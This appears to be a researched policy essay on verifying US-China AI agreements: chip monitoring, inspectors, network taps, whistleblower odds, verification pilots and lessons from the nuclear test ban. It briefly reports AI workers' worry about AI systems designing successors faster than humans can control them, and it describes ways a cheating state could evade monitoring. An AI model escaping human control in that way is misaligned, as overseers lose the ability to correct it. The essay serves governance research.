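Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. Their most hopeful estimate was for a small secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can take snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They assumed that political leaders would strongly support the work and that anyone trying to cheat would have the resources of a state.

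Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could detect violations by itself if fully built. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment has not been built yet. Engineers still need, for example, a way to detect training records that a cheat has designed to pass checks that re-run only part of the training.

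Extra layers help most if they fail independently. If three independent layers each have a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one catches it is 88 percent. But a state that frightens its engineers into silence makes both the whistleblower programme and the interviews fail. If those two always fail together, the chance drops to 75 percent.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, algorithms will improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. Even so, they judged that some kinds of agreement could already be verified.

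| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
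| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

To verify rules on data centres, states would have to install purpose-built monitoring devices. They would also need a shared data centre that both sides have inspected, where software could analyse secret records without showing them to anyone.

These forecasts depend on people doing the work. Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, estimated in August that only about 15 engineers worldwide were working full-time on verification technology, and that total spending on it had been under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British firm that builds verification equipment, and acknowledges a commercial interest. If the figures are roughly right, the five years of serious effort have hardly begun. In November 2026 Shih and colleagues, a US-Chinese team, still described verification mechanisms as varying in maturity,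 and said that finding practical ones acceptable to both countries would take more research and testing.

### Inspectors in place of sensors

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments don't need to wait for all this technology, because more access "can often substitute" for it. Suppose two countries agree to declare where their AI chips are. Chips could in principle report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places, but an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report. Inspectors could instead visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. MIRI says states could do this almost immediately.

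Inspectors could also help enforce a ban on large training runs without seeing code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Answering users' questions requires little outside traffic because text is small, but training one model across many groups requires a great deal because the groups have to keep exchanging updates to the weights.

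Suppose a connection carries one megabyte per second. It can transmit about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. But a full set of updates for a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes and would take more than nine days to send. Training usually needs many thousands of such exchanges. If engineers compressed the updates a hundredfold, each exchange would still take over two hours, though better methods of training across distant sites could weaken the limit further.

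Access can replace technology in these cases because the inspector can see what the rule is about, the host can't easily fake it, and the host can tolerate what the inspector learns. Other rules fail one of these conditions. A rack of chips looks the same to a visitor whether it is being used to answer questions or to train a model, so without a limit on connections, the inspector has to see logs, code or data to tell which. Inspectors also can't visit sites they don't know about.

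Giving inspectors access to an evaluation also does not improve a poor test. An inspector could watch every step and still not know whether the evaluation missed a dangerous ability. MIRI notes that in 2026 the abilities of AI models were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and suggests that the tests might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development.

### The objection from secrecy

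The main objection to using inspectors instead is that they see too much. According to an article in Lawfare, older forms of verification tended to rely on people looking at sensitive things, such as nuclear weapons systems. With computing methods that protect privacy, the other side would see only the result of a check. If a state sends an inspector because those methods aren't ready, it is asking its rival to give up the protection they were meant to provide.

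The objection is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A count of chips reveals how much computing power a country has, but rivals can already estimate some of that from satellite images and electricity use. Even brief access to training code could reveal methods that are very valuable to a competitor. Scher and Thiergart say that monitors might classify a data centre's work from its power use more reliably if they first had temporary access to the code, so even a sensor that seems unintrusive may depend on intrusive access.

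Governments can rehearse an inspection to find out how much it would expose before they agree to a real one. Milton describes mock weapons inspections that Britain carried out at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A government could do the same at a data centre, with its own experts playing the foreign inspectors and writing down everything they learned. This would need no treaty or new technology. The exercise would replace some of the speculation about leakage with evidence, though the experts might miss something that a rival's analysts would recognise.

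### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Whistleblowers expose less confidential information than inspectors if the programme is narrow. Baker and colleagues propose a version in which employees would report only breaches of the agreement, and the reports would not be public. An engineer could therefore report a secret training run without making public how it worked.

If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 know, it falls to 18 percent. It is also 18 percent if 200 know but the state has chosen staff so loyal that each has only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting. The chances are not actually independent, since one harsh punishment could deter everybody.

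AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Anthropic found in June that its Claude models were already writing most of the code added to its own codebase (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might eventually need a few dozen, so a whistleblower programme that would work today could become much weaker within a few years.

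Interviewers can ask staff the same questions separately and look for contradictions. This works poorly against people who have rehearsed their answers. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

A state can spy without the other side's permission. But its findings are harder to use in public, because other countries can't easily check them and the state may not want to reveal its sources. Spying also doesn't solve the problem of secrecy, since the state being spied on can't control what the spies take. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear, which makes them a reasonable stopgap but a weak basis for an agreement in which a single missed violation could be disastrous.

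### Pilots and cheaper proofs

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects that are trying to move the technical methods out of the laboratory. In one, Amodo is fitting network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines, to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines them with DiFR, the method that reruns a sample of a model's answers and checks that the words match within a tolerance. The taps give the verifier a record that the operator did not write, which helps show whether the operator's logs are complete.

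Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where attackers try to defeat verification methods. Its racks of Nvidia H100 servers are inside a research cluster, and a government pays for the team of attackers. That team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Most verification methods have never been tested this way. Neither project has yet shown that its methods would withstand attack in a large data centre run by a hostile state, whose attackers would have far more time and money.

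Both sides of an agreement also have to trust the monitoring equipment. The host fears that a network tap will pass its secrets to the other side, and the verifier fears that the host will break into the tap and change its records. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala discussed how cheaper formal verification could help remove vulnerabilities from software and hardware.

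Formal verification has been rare because it took so much expert labour. Proving the secure operating system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years. AI models could take over much of this labour. Two rival states can each run the proof checker themselves, so neither has to trust the other's engineers or the AI that wrote the proof.

Such a proof covers only specific properties. For example, it might show that a network tap's software can't crash with a memory error. That would rule out a common kind of flaw, but it would not show that the device never leaks information through the timing of its signals, or that its chip has no backdoors. The two sides would still have to agree on what the device must never do, write that as a formal statement, and confirm that the installed device runs the software they checked.

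### What AI workers asked for

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Nolan, they wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across all the leading developers, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main worry was AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control.

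In the statement, the signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told *Fortune* that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement also did not specify which claims the tools should be able to verify, though a tool built for one claim may be useless for another. Amodo offers some candidates, such as "this data centre is only running models, not training them", but says that engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

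AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week later, discusses rules the United States could impose on its own developers. Compliance with these rules would be easier to verify than compliance with a treaty, because a government can compel a company on its territory to produce records, and MIRI notes that domestic companies tend to be less willing to break the law than rival states are to cheat. But domestic rules would not reassure anyone who fears that a foreign developer will use any delay they cause to catch up.

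### What governments have done since

The United States and China have taken small steps. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, although Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a new dialogue on "superintelligence" would also let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

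An alert channel needs little verification, because each side decides what to report. The military promise is much harder to check, because an observer can't see whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. Harack and colleagues expected only limited verification in this area even after five years of work. Exchanging test methods may prove more useful for verification, because two countries can't agree on what a result means unless they agree on the test.

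Britain announced about £600 million of AI funding in October 2026, mostly for security. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists £120 million more for the AI Security Institute but no programme for verifying international agreements, though the institute may spend some of its money on one. The package also includes a £15 million prize for using AI to solve public policy problems, equal to Milton's upper estimate of total world spending to date on verification technology.

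The US government's own testing has become harder for outsiders to judge. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government uses a secret framework to decide which advanced models companies may release. The group Protect Democracy sued for information and received 132 pages of records that revealed very little. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A foreign government would have reason to discount that centre's verdicts on American models.

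One response is to let countries without leading AI companies do the verifying. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia, which has no leading developer to favour and no advanced AI programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. The article concedes that China would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, and suggests a role for Australia within an international body instead.

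### What counts as adequate verification

People who build verification technology tend to treat the remaining obstacles as engineering problems. The Center for Humane Technology holds that nuclear agreements happened "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they could count warheads and tell weapons work from power plants. On this view, AI verification is behind mainly because few people work on it, which more funding would fix.

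Panda and James McKeon's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) disagrees about the main obstacle. Both have experience in nuclear policy, and they accept that technology limited nuclear verification but think domestic and international politics limited it more. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made a similar case in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a study of the nuclear test-ban debates. People who disagreed about whether a treaty was desirable also disagreed about how much verification it needed, so better instruments did not settle the argument.

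Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, described the usual American standard to the Senate in 1988. He said verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the cheat any benefit. Engineers can shorten the time it takes to detect a violation, but they cannot decide which violations are significant or how quickly a government would respond.

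Suppose a secret training run takes four months, monitors discover it after three, and the other side then needs six months to train a similar model. The cheat has a five-month lead. If better sensors reveal the run after one month, the lead falls to three. Someone who thinks a leading model gives its owner a modest advantage would call either monitoring system adequate, while someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly might think even a three-month lead is decisive. Better sensors can't settle that disagreement because it is about how much a lead matters.

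Panda and McKeon warn that the greater the possible consequences of a technology, the harder governments find it to set worst-case scenarios aside. This makes AI a difficult case, because a government that plans around the worst case will reject any verification system that can miss something. Better monitoring could even make agreement harder if it makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, a feedback loop that Daley describes.

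The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a numerical standard in its nuclear inspections. It tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. States could choose a similar threshold for AI, but they would have to renegotiate it because the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how intensive verification was in past arms agreements. Such a measure could help negotiators compare proposals, but it could not establish how much verification is enough.

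### Two decades of joint testing

The history of the nuclear test ban supports both views. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. They studied how countries could share seismic records to detect underground nuclear tests. They tried out their system in large international exercises in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. Countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it provided for a worldwide monitoring network that built on this work.

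People who see the problem as engineering conclude that the technical work has to come before the negotiations. Negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994 and took less than three years. Finishing that quickly would have been much harder if the negotiators had also had to invent the monitoring network. The exercises revealed faults in the system while mistakes still did little harm, and scientists from rival countries learned to trust the same data because they had collected it together.

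But the seismologists had worked for almost 18 years before governments were ready to negotiate, and better seismology alone did not bring about the talks or secure agreement once they began. India blocked the treaty text in Geneva, mainly because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament. According to the Lowy article, Australia then took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. In 1999 the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and opponents argued that a state could still hide very small tests. The treaty has never entered into force, although its monitoring stations operate around the world.

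The political view is therefore probably right about what decides whether states reach an agreement, but it is a poor argument against funding the technology. Panda and McKeon themselves want technical work to start now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led rival powers to cooperate comparatively quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments would have to use whatever methods already worked.

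There may not be two decades to prepare for AI verification, and the technology to be monitored keeps changing. The seismic signal of an underground explosion is much the same now as it was in 1976, while a monitoring system designed for today's training methods could be out of date in a few years. AI verification also lacks an equivalent of the Geneva group, in which scientists from rival states test the same equipment year after year. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts, and Shih and colleagues discuss research that both the United States and China could trust. Either would cost little compared with a treaty, and engineers from both countries could begin by working together to try to break a system like Amodo's.
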